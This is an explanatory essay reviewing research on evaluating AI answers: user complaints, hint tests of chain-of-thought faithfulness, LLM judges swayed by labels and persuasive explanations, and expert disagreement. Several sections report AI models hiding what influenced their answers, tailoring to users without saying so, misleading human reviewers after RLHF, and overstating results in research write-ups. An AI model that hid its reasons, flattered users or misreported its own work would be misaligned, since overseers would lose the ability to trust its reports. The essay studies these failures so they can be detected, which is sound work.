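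Challenges are also concentrated in certain conversations. After a user challenged an answer, their next message was another challenge 35% of the time, compared with 10% after they accepted one. Most of this repetition comes from differences between conversations, such as their topics, rather than from the order of the messages. Differences between conversations accounted for about 21% of the variation in whether users questioned an answer. As a result, 1,000 messages from 200 conversations of five messages each carry only about as much information as 550 independent messages, and a developer who treats them all as independent will overstate the precision of a complaint rate.

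A language model assigned the labels, and one person reviewed a sample. The reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but Biswas and Lin did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed.

### Why silence is not approval

Biswas and Lin do not count every answer without a complaint as a success. Their category "accepting" means only that the user went on without a visible check or challenge, and the user may have looked the answer up elsewhere. They also left out answers that received no reply.

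The Qwen Team's instructions make a similar distinction. "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" counts as neutral because "okay" may only mark a change of subject. "Based on this data structure, add a created_at field" counts as positive because the user is building on the assistant's work.

Users can't complain about faults they haven't noticed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure visible if the user reacts to it and invisible if they don't. It points out that a user may even thank the model for a wrong answer. One conversation can contain both kinds of failure, as when a user corrects a date but doesn't notice that the model didn't meet another of their requirements.

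Users who notice a fault may deal with it without writing a complaint. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) asked participants how they usually correct mistakes in a chat. Almost all (94.1%) said they send a follow-up message, but 70.6% also copy an earlier prompt, change it and resend it, 35.3% edit earlier messages and 23.5% start a new conversation. The percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the sample was probably very small. Still, a program that looks only for critical replies would miss many of these corrections.

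The absence of a complaint can be only weak evidence that an answer is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are faulty, and users notice ten of the faults but complain about only five. Of the 95 answers without a complaint, 15 are faulty, so the absence of a complaint lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 16%.

Some researchers nevertheless treat neutral messages as positive labels. Peng and colleagues did this for about 12,300 messages that were close to praise in the same conversation and similar in topic. They checked 20 examples and judged that the user was likely to be pleased with the answer in 18 of them, which is compatible with an error rate from about 1% to 30%. They did not check whether the answers were correct.

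## Explanations written by models

Users often give a reason when they complain about an answer, and a language model can give one for any answer or verdict it writes. Researchers tend to see this ability as an advantage. Chehbouni and colleagues quote a paper that praises language models for explaining their labels, which human annotators often don't do.

A developer can use a rationale as a report of why the model gave its answer, or as evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a traveller pastes in a timetable and writes, "I think my train leaves from platform 4. Is that right?" The model replies that it does, because the timetable lists platform 4. If the timetable does list platform 4, the rationale is good evidence, which is what the traveller needs. But it is a false report if the model would have agreed with whatever platform the traveller suggested, and a developer looking for hidden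 bias needs accurate reports. In that case, an accurate report would be "Platform 4, because you said so", which gives no evidence that the answer is right.

### The hidden-hint test

Nobody can yet read a large model's reasons for an answer from the numbers inside it, so researchers add a possible cause to the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

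Turpin and colleagues made this test widely known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The models they tested argued for the answer the hint favoured without mentioning the hint. In 2025, Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the rate at which these models mentioned the hints they had relied on was often below 20%. It adds that they are still more faithful than comparable models without this training.

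Faithfulness differs greatly between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found a gap of 50 percentage points between the most and least faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared these models' long reasoning texts with the shorter answers that users see, in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of cases overall, and the rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Whether a rationale looks faithful can therefore depend on which text the developer reads.

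That study counted every answer that matched a misleading hint as influenced by it, but some of the matches were probably coincidences. If a model would get 30% of four-option questions wrong without the hint, and its errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, 10% of its answers would match the hint by chance. A rationale that doesn't mention the hint would be accurate in those cases.

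### Hints from emails and notes

Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message, but chatbots now also use tools to read emails, notes and browsing histories. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received text about the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a direct summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

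The researchers checked whether the reasoning text stated an intention to fit the answer to the user's views. Merely mentioning those views was not enough. Their main measure of hidden influence is:

hidden tailoring = share of answers that follow the user's view × (1 − share of those answers with a stated intention)

For example, if half the answers follow the user's view and the intention to do so appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, hidden tailoring occurs in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers.

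All 15 models stated the intention more often when the information was direct, and more often when it came in the user's message than through a tool. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because each of the 11 models given a separate reading test identified the user's side more than 80% of the time. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven, but sometimes only because they became less open about information in the user's message. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

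In each condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's view. There were only two sides to choose from, so some answers would have matched by chance, and the models would have had no tailoring to report. This could make the models look less open about tailoring than they were, but it does not easily explain the gap between the message and tool conditions, since the text was identical in both.

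### What a mention is worth

Training or adjusting a model to mention hints may make bias in its answers easier to find without reducing it. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal calculations. Steering made the three small models they tested less likely to use a hint without acknowledging it, but the models relied on hints about as often as before.

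*Lie to Me* cites work arguing that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced it. For instance, a hint might lead a model to examine option B first, but the arguments it then finds might determine its answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how much each written step in a model's reasoning changes the expected outcome. Without a hint, the small model Qwen3-1.7B typically wrote at least one step that made a lasting difference of 0.1 or more. With a hint, most of its responses contained no such step, which suggests the hint had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began.

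Researchers can also delete part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) illustrates this with the question of where people can read books. Some models failed the test because their answers stayed the same. But a question this easy needs little reasoning, so failing shows only that the models didn't need the deleted text to answer it.

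### Labels that change a judge's verdict

Researchers test LLM judges in the same way, by attaching irrelevant labels to two answers and then swapping the labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as model-written. The judges' justifications never mentioned the labels.

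Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. In one experiment, they labelled one text in each pair as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. The shift in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the first text's win rate when labelled 2025 and its win rate when labelled 1950.

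| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: rationales mentioning the date | Creative: shift | Creative: rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on creative texts and never mentioned the date.

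A date can be a sensible reason to prefer one factual explanation over another, since an account of genetics from 1950 would be badly out of date. A judge that uses the date should still say so, and the date is hardly a reason to prefer one story over another. The date affected Gemma's verdicts almost as much on creative texts as on factual ones, but its rationales mentioned the date only for the factual texts, so a developer can't rely on rationales to find such a bias.

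These judges had to give their verdict before their reason. A language model writes its text in sequence, so a reason that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) measured changes in both verdicts and explanations, and tested a way to make judges collect evidence first. Five small language models acted as judges, and each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither was better. Two people checked 100 of the pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

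The researchers varied the labels on the summaries:

| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| True | One summary labelled as a language model's, the other as a traditional program's |
| Flipped | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carried no information |
| Revealed afterwards | Flipped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise the verdict |

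(The names are a little misleading, because a language model had written both summaries in most pairs, so even the "true" labels were partly false.)

Tapwal and colleagues compared the verdicts in each condition with those in the blind condition, which had no labels. Gemma-2-9B preferred the first summary in 540 of 1,000 pairs without labels and in all 1,000 with true labels. Across the five judges, true labels raised the first summary's share by 29 to 49 percentage points. The placebo badges also had large effects, pushing four judges towards the first summary and one towards the second.

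The paper's main text concludes that judges giving a direct verdict hardly followed the flipped labels, but its appendix describes the same judges as strongly drawn to them. The appendix fits the results of the final condition better. When the researchers revealed the true labels, these judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, which would be unlikely if they had been ignoring the labels.

For explanations, the researchers looked only at pairs where the verdict had stayed the same. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated:

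explanation shift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, so the shift runs from 0 to 1. The paper reports shifts of 0.75 to 0.81, which would require similarities of about −0.5 to −0.6. Similarities that low are implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

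Another measure was the share of explanations that were closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other one. Mistral-7B had the highest share, about 43%, and three judges had 10% or less. These numbers do not show that labels changed the judges' reasons, because there is no such measurement for blind explanations. The evidence that labels changed their verdicts is much stronger.

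Tapwal and colleagues compared direct verdicts with two other methods of judging summaries. In one, the judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the other, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the texts but giving no scores or verdict. The researchers then locked the notes, and the judge used only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The summary with the highest total won.

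They also tested whether padding a summary with redundant text, or rewriting it in a more confident tone, improved its chances.

| | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties per 1,000 pairs, no labels | 0 | 710–840 | 824–937 |
| Ties per 1,000 pairs, true labels | 0 | 76–215 | 825–925 |
| Verdicts changed when true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
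| Shift towards the padded summary (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift towards the confident summary (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

Listing criteria helped judges recognise ties, but most of this benefit disappeared when the summaries had labels. Listing criteria also made judges more easily swayed by padding and confidence, perhaps because criteria such as completeness and fluency gave them more opportunities to reward style.

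Fixing the evidence first looks far better, but a judge that always answered "tie" would look better still on most of these measures, because a tie was the right verdict for nearly all these pairs. The paper does not show that the method can still identify the better of two summaries when they differ in quality, and it gives no margins of error.

### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

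An explanation can also mislead a judge about the answer it accompanies. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built JUPE, a test of this effect that uses questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. In the main test, 14 judges assessed 96 wrong and 84 right answers written by GPT-5.4 mini. The judges saw the image but no reference answer, and rated each answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

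The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. A plain explanation was an ordinary justification written after the answer. In other versions, the judge saw the reasoning steps written together with the answer, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques. The average results were:

| | No explanation | Plain explanation | Reasoning steps | Persuasive argument |
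|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept both wrong and right answers. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate a change in the judges' leniency from a change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It uses z(*p*), the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. z(0.5) is 0, and smaller values of *p* give negative results.

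Discriminability, *d′*, measures how well a judge tells wrong answers from right ones:

*d′* = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

The criterion, *c*, measures how readily it rejects answers of either kind:

*c* = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

A *d′* of zero means that the judge rejects right answers as often as wrong ones. A negative *c* means that it leans towards accepting answers. The averages for plain explanations give:

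| | z(wrong rejected) | z(right rejected) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | −0.533 | −1.146 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The judges became much more lenient but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues measured leniency with *c*, where lower values are more lenient, and the ability to tell answers apart with *d′*. They calculated the changes for each judge and averaged them, getting −0.39 for *c* and +0.04 for *d′*. The range for the change in *d′*, from −0.16 to +0.26, includes zero. Judging accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because fewer mistakes on right answers offset most of the extra mistakes on wrong ones.

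A developer who looked only at judging accuracy would therefore miss a serious problem: explanations can lead judges to accept more answers from a weaker model than from a better one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. At the average rates, the judges would accept 69% of its answers without explanations and 81% with them. They would accept only 73% of the answers from a model that is right 80% of the time but gives no explanations.

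### What the explanation has to contain

Two control conditions show that the content of the explanation matters. An empty explanation, which mentioned "key visual elements" but nothing specific, made judges slightly stricter, raising *c* by 0.08. Reasoning borrowed from a different question made them much stricter, raising *c* by 0.95, and they rejected 54% of right answers. So judges responded to reasoning that supported the particular answer, whether or not the image backed it up.

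Persuasive language had no additional effect on average. Judges' rejection of wrong answers fell by 15.2 points with threats and by 14.4 points with dense factual detail. Across the 41 techniques, how rhetorical the explanations were did not correlate with how much they misled the judges.

Persuasive explanations also led judges to accept more wrong answers on easy questions, though the effect was smaller. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 questions that most models could solve. The judges' own answers to these questions were correct 93% of the time. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw a persuasive one. The same model could evidently write convincing support for its deliberately wrong answers. An explanation is evidence for an answer only to the extent that the model is less able to write a convincing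 one for a wrong answer.

Chatbots usually combine the answer and the explanation in one text, which may raise ratings of wrong answers more than a separate explanation does. In a test with six judges, separate explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while combining the explanation and answer in one response raised it by 20 to 23 points.

### Two exceptions and five attempted remedies

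Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain explanations. Its criterion moved by almost the same small amount with empty explanations as with real ones, so Gemini seems to have responded more to the presence of text than to its content.

Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With plain explanations, it rejected 38.5% of wrong answers instead of 28.1%, and 16.7% of right answers instead of 22.6%. Its accuracy rose from about 51% to 59%. However, empty explanations also helped it tell them apart, so the arguments may not account for all of the improvement. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, the share of wrong answers Luna rejected fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with plain explanations.

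The researchers tried adding one sentence to the instructions of ten judges who were shown persuasive arguments:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
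| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Instructing the models to be conservative worked best, recovering a little over a third of the lost rejections. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

The judges had little or no room to follow the instructions to solve the question or summarise the explanation first, which put those instructions at a disadvantage in the test. The judges could output only a letter for their verdict, and the researchers had set the commercial models' reasoning to the lowest available level. Judges that can write out a full solution before seeing the explanation might do better.

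Hiding the explanation avoids the problem entirely. But this is no use when the explanation is what needs checking, as with a mathematical proof.

### Human readers

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to win human approval and then had people judge the answers within a time limit. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

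Confident wording can mislead people who read model-written explanations, as it can mislead users who vote on answers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The study multiplied such reliance rates by how often each model was confident but wrong, and estimated that people would rely on a confident wrong answer nearly 10% of the time with GPT-4o and 40% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. This estimate assumes that people trust confident answers equally whether they are right or wrong, so the true risk is lower if readers can spot some of the errors.

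People also tend to like explanations, but that doesn't mean explanations improve their judgement. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims with the help of an AI system. Those who received explanations of its verdict or its uncertainty gave them higher ratings for helpfulness than participants without explanations gave the help they got. Many used the explanations as summaries of the evidence. One participant reported being able to "spot errors in the AI's logic", but another found some explanations of uncertainty "very contradictory and confused".

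The participant who spotted errors compared the system's reasons with the evidence. This takes time and some knowledge of the subject, and a fluent explanation can make it seem unnecessary. The parent in the example of the constipated baby could confirm that fluids soften the stool and still not learn that water is dangerous for an infant.

A critique may help more than an explanation because it directs the reader to a possible fault. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. Reviewers working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Programmers can often test whether a reported bug is real, which is harder with a criticism of medical or legal advice.

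### When a rationale is useful

Rationales can still be useful as reports despite the failures in hint tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer generally helps other models predict its behaviour. About 7% of explanations from leading models and 15% of those from two very small ones caused all the predicting models to be wrong, which the study called highly misleading. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas and most with predictions of diabetes.

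This is compatible with the hint tests, because a model's explanation may accurately describe how it usually weighs age and blood sugar but omit an unusual influence, such as a remark about what an expert thinks. A developer can therefore use a judge's rationales to form a hypothesis about its habits. Swapping the labels or the order of the answers and seeing whether the verdict changes is a safer way to test for a particular bias.

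Asking a judge to reason before its verdict allows the reasons to affect the outcome, but it may not improve the judgement. Cai and colleagues tested this with six smaller judges. When the answers came without explanations, the judges rated right answers 13.0 points higher than wrong ones on a 100-point scale if they gave an immediate verdict, and 12.7 points higher if they reasoned first. The questions were about images, and written reasoning may help less with these than with arithmetic or law.

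Explanations are most useful as evidence when they contain claims that someone can check. In one example from JUPE, a model had to identify the country with the second-lowest income per person in 2016 from a chart. It explained that Pakistan's line ended lowest and Ethiopia's just above it. Anyone can check this by looking at the right-hand edge of the chart, even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

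Developers can make rationales easier to check by requiring the model to quote the passage that supports each claim. A simple program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source. A reviewer still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim and whether the model has left out another passage that contradicts it. For example, a model might quote a contract clause that allows refunds but omit the next clause, which excludes sale items.

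Checks like these matter more as models do longer pieces of work, because users may read only the model's summary. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which leading models had to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had never seen. The models' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch had a measured human result for comparison, but a company that asks a model for an original discovery may have only the write-up until someone repeats the experiments.

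## How user signals compare with expert labels, and how far experts agree

When developers can't rely on user ratings or model explanations, they usually turn to expert labels and use them to check everything else, including thumbs-up rates, LLM judges and reward models. This works only if experts notice what users miss and mostly agree with one another.

### What users and experts each miss

The most direct way to compare users with experts is to have both judge the same answers. Shekar and colleagues came close to this in their study of medical answers. Lay people called 95% of the GPT-3 answers that physicians judged accurate valid, and 87% of those judged inaccurate. On a set with equal numbers of each, lay people would agree with the physicians on (95 + 13) / 2 = 54% of answers, compared with 50% for random guessing. Nearly all their errors would be inaccurate answers they accepted.

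Experts miss different things than users do. In Bean and colleagues' study, a doctor grading only the answers the models gave on their own would not have learned that people using the models often made mistakes.

Users and experts can also notice different problems in code. A manager who asks for a script that produces a sales report can see at once that it covers the wrong month. A security specialist may notice that the script exposes customer data, but can't know which month the manager wanted.

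| What a judge of the answer needs to know | User | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| The aim behind the question | Knows it | Has to guess it from the text |
| Whether the answer was usable | Finds out by trying | Can only predict |
| Whether the statements are true | Often can't tell | Usually can, given time |
| Whether a warning is missing | Rarely notices | Notices if familiar with the danger |
| What happened weeks later | May know but seldom reports it | Doesn't know |

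User ratings and expert labels can correlate poorly even when both groups judge well, but users have less reason than experts to be careful. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025) found that if careless or hostile visitors cast 10% of the votes on an open leaderboard, models can move by up to five places.

### Three psychiatrists and a shared rubric

Careful experts can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in mental health, where no laboratory test can identify a good reply. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

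Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 replies on eight factors without knowing which model had written them. A rubric described each point on the five-point scales, and the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences. Their 8,640 ratings gave these results:

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
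| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Under a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all the single-rater ICCs are below that. Even when three psychiatrists' ratings are averaged, the ICC is always below 0.60, where the guideline's "good" range begins.

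In the paper's table, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points, followed by replies about suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566). The abstract instead says that replies about suicide and self-harm divided them most. They disagreed least about replies on ADHD (0.461). For scale, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 deviate from their average by a mean of 0.67 points, and ratings of 4, 4 and 5 by 0.44. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the test doesn't account for picking two categories near opposite ends of a list of ten.

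Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical philosophies. They argue first that the differences were consistent. Psychiatrist A's ratings averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. A rated the same reply higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, whereas random errors would have made the two shares roughly equal.

Their second argument comes from interviews after the ratings. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and usually passed a reply that avoided it. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and never seek help. C wanted replies to allow for the user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 for boundaries. A was satisfied if a reply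 didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

There is strong evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards, especially on boundaries, where A's average score was 1.69 points above C's. Some of the other evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper takes the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a difference in strictness can make alpha negative by itself. If one person scores three replies 4, 4 and 5 and another scores them 2, 2 and 3, they rank the replies identically, yet the version of alpha for numerical scores is −0.36. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together.

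The paper also stresses that when A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Since C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, this figure would be nearly as high even if their ratings were unrelated.

The paper's inconsistent reading of the harm scales is a larger problem. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats C's high harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) as evidence that C saw more danger than the others. If 5 is the best score, C saw very little danger, so the claim that C was consistently the most critical depends on which reading is right. Scores this close to the top of the scale also vary little between replies, which lowers the ICC even when raters differ only slightly.

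Finally, the researchers held the interviews after the ratings and used them to explain the disagreements they had found. People's explanations of their own judgements, like models' explanations, can be plausible and still leave out what influenced those judgements. It would be a better test to have raters state their clinical philosophy before seeing any replies, as Jafari and colleagues recommend for future studies.

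The study shows that qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much despite a shared rubric and joint practice, but three raters are too few to show how common each view is in the profession. Only one rater held each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effects of a philosophy from that person's habits. The reported margins of error are narrow because there were many replies, and they don't reflect how much the results might change with three different psychiatrists. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent.

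Differences in strictness distort comparisons between models less if every expert rates every model, because a strict expert then lowers all the models' scores. If the replies are divided among the experts, a model whose replies all went to expert A would score about half a point higher than an equally good model whose replies all went to expert C.

### Physicians and their automated graders

HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, uses narrower questions. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later test of medical research tasks. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians make the same yes-or-no decisions on 34 shared criteria.

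Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had exactly two raters, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they marked 77% of the criteria as met, much of their agreement would be expected by chance. Treating every case as a pair gives a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.36, and implies that when one physician marked a criterion as unmet, the other agreed only about half the time. This is more worrying for developers than the overall disagreement rate, because they use such labels mainly to find faults.

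The choice of statistic can considerably change how strong the agreement looks. EvidenceAgentBench reports Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently and is less affected when most verdicts are the same. On the HealthBench figures, AC1 would be about 0.65. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, slightly less often than in HealthBench, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51. Only about half of the Japanese criteria were met, so agreement by chance was less likely.

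Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to identify the sources of disagreement. Differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The study treats the remaining 81.8% as disagreement over particular cases. However, its statistical model has no term for differences between the answers, so this share also includes variation from cases where both physicians agreed that one answer met a criterion and another didn't. The disagreement rate implies that such cases account for about a quarter of the share.

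Most of the rest is disagreement that the study couldn't explain. Some of it may come from physicians who would judge the same answer differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast tissue with abnormal cells and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Showing each expert a few answers twice would measure this, but HealthBench didn't include such repeats.

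OpenAI's automated grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. The measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) for "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and the physicians' scores against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme.

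Later tests of other graders gave mixed results. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on the same physicians' labels, and it scored 0.698, above the physicians' 0.672. In *JHealthBench-L*, the graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 of the English cases, below the physicians' 0.728.

Graders with similar agreement scores can still produce different results. *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. On the part of HealthBench that uses the shared criteria, Gemma scored the model 6.4 points lower. On the full test and its hardest part, Gemma gave the model a higher score when it used little reasoning than OpenAI had reported for its most thorough reasoning setting. Adding a fixed number of points can't correct for differences in both directions, so two models can be compared fairly only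 if the same grader marks both.

### Professionals judging finished work

OpenAI also tests models on longer tasks, such as producing reports, spreadsheets and slides. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals from each one compare a model's work with a human's. The graders weren't told which was which, but they may sometimes have guessed, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

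A verdict counted as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The measure of agreement was:

agreement = average of (1 − |first grader's verdict − second grader's verdict|)

Two professionals agreed at 70.8% on this measure. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with professionals at 65.7%.

The five-point gap looks small partly because even an uninformative grader can score high on this scale. A tie is never more than half a point from any other verdict, so a grader that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. If a quarter of the professionals' verdicts were ties, it would score 62.5%, close to the automated grader's actual score. Patwardhan and colleagues don't correct for chance, arguing that the usual statistics suit ordered verdicts less well. But Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores, which would have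 made the result easier to interpret.

| Labels | Measure | Experts with each other | Automated grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, graded by Gemma 4 31B | macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| 52 HealthBench cases in *JHealthBench-L* | macro F1 | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| GDPval | average agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% |

The percentages in the last row can't be compared with the F1 scores above them.

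The automated grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, possibly because it favoured work like its own. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if the graders stay just as careful. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts over the automated grader.

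### How poor labels hide good and bad models

An automated grader can agree with experts more than they agree with each other without judging better than they do. For example, suppose several experts each judge whether 100 answers are acceptable. They all make the same mistake on ten answers, perhaps because they learned an outdated rule, and each makes ten more mistakes at random on the other 90. Each expert is therefore right 80 times.

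Two models judge the same answers. The first is always right. The second has learned the experts' shared mistake but makes no others.

| Comparison | Agreement with an expert | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 82% | 80% |
| Perfect model | 80% | 100% |
| Model with the experts' shared bias | 90% | 90% |

The perfect model looks slightly worse than an expert, and the biased model looks far better than both. More experts of the same kind would not help, because the majority would still be wrong on the ten answers.

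In Hardy's study of classroom teaching ratings, stricter checks removed part of the models' apparent advantage over human raters. They also revealed misleading correlations, as well as racial biases in both the models and the human raters. A developer who looked only at agreement with the experts would have missed these biases.

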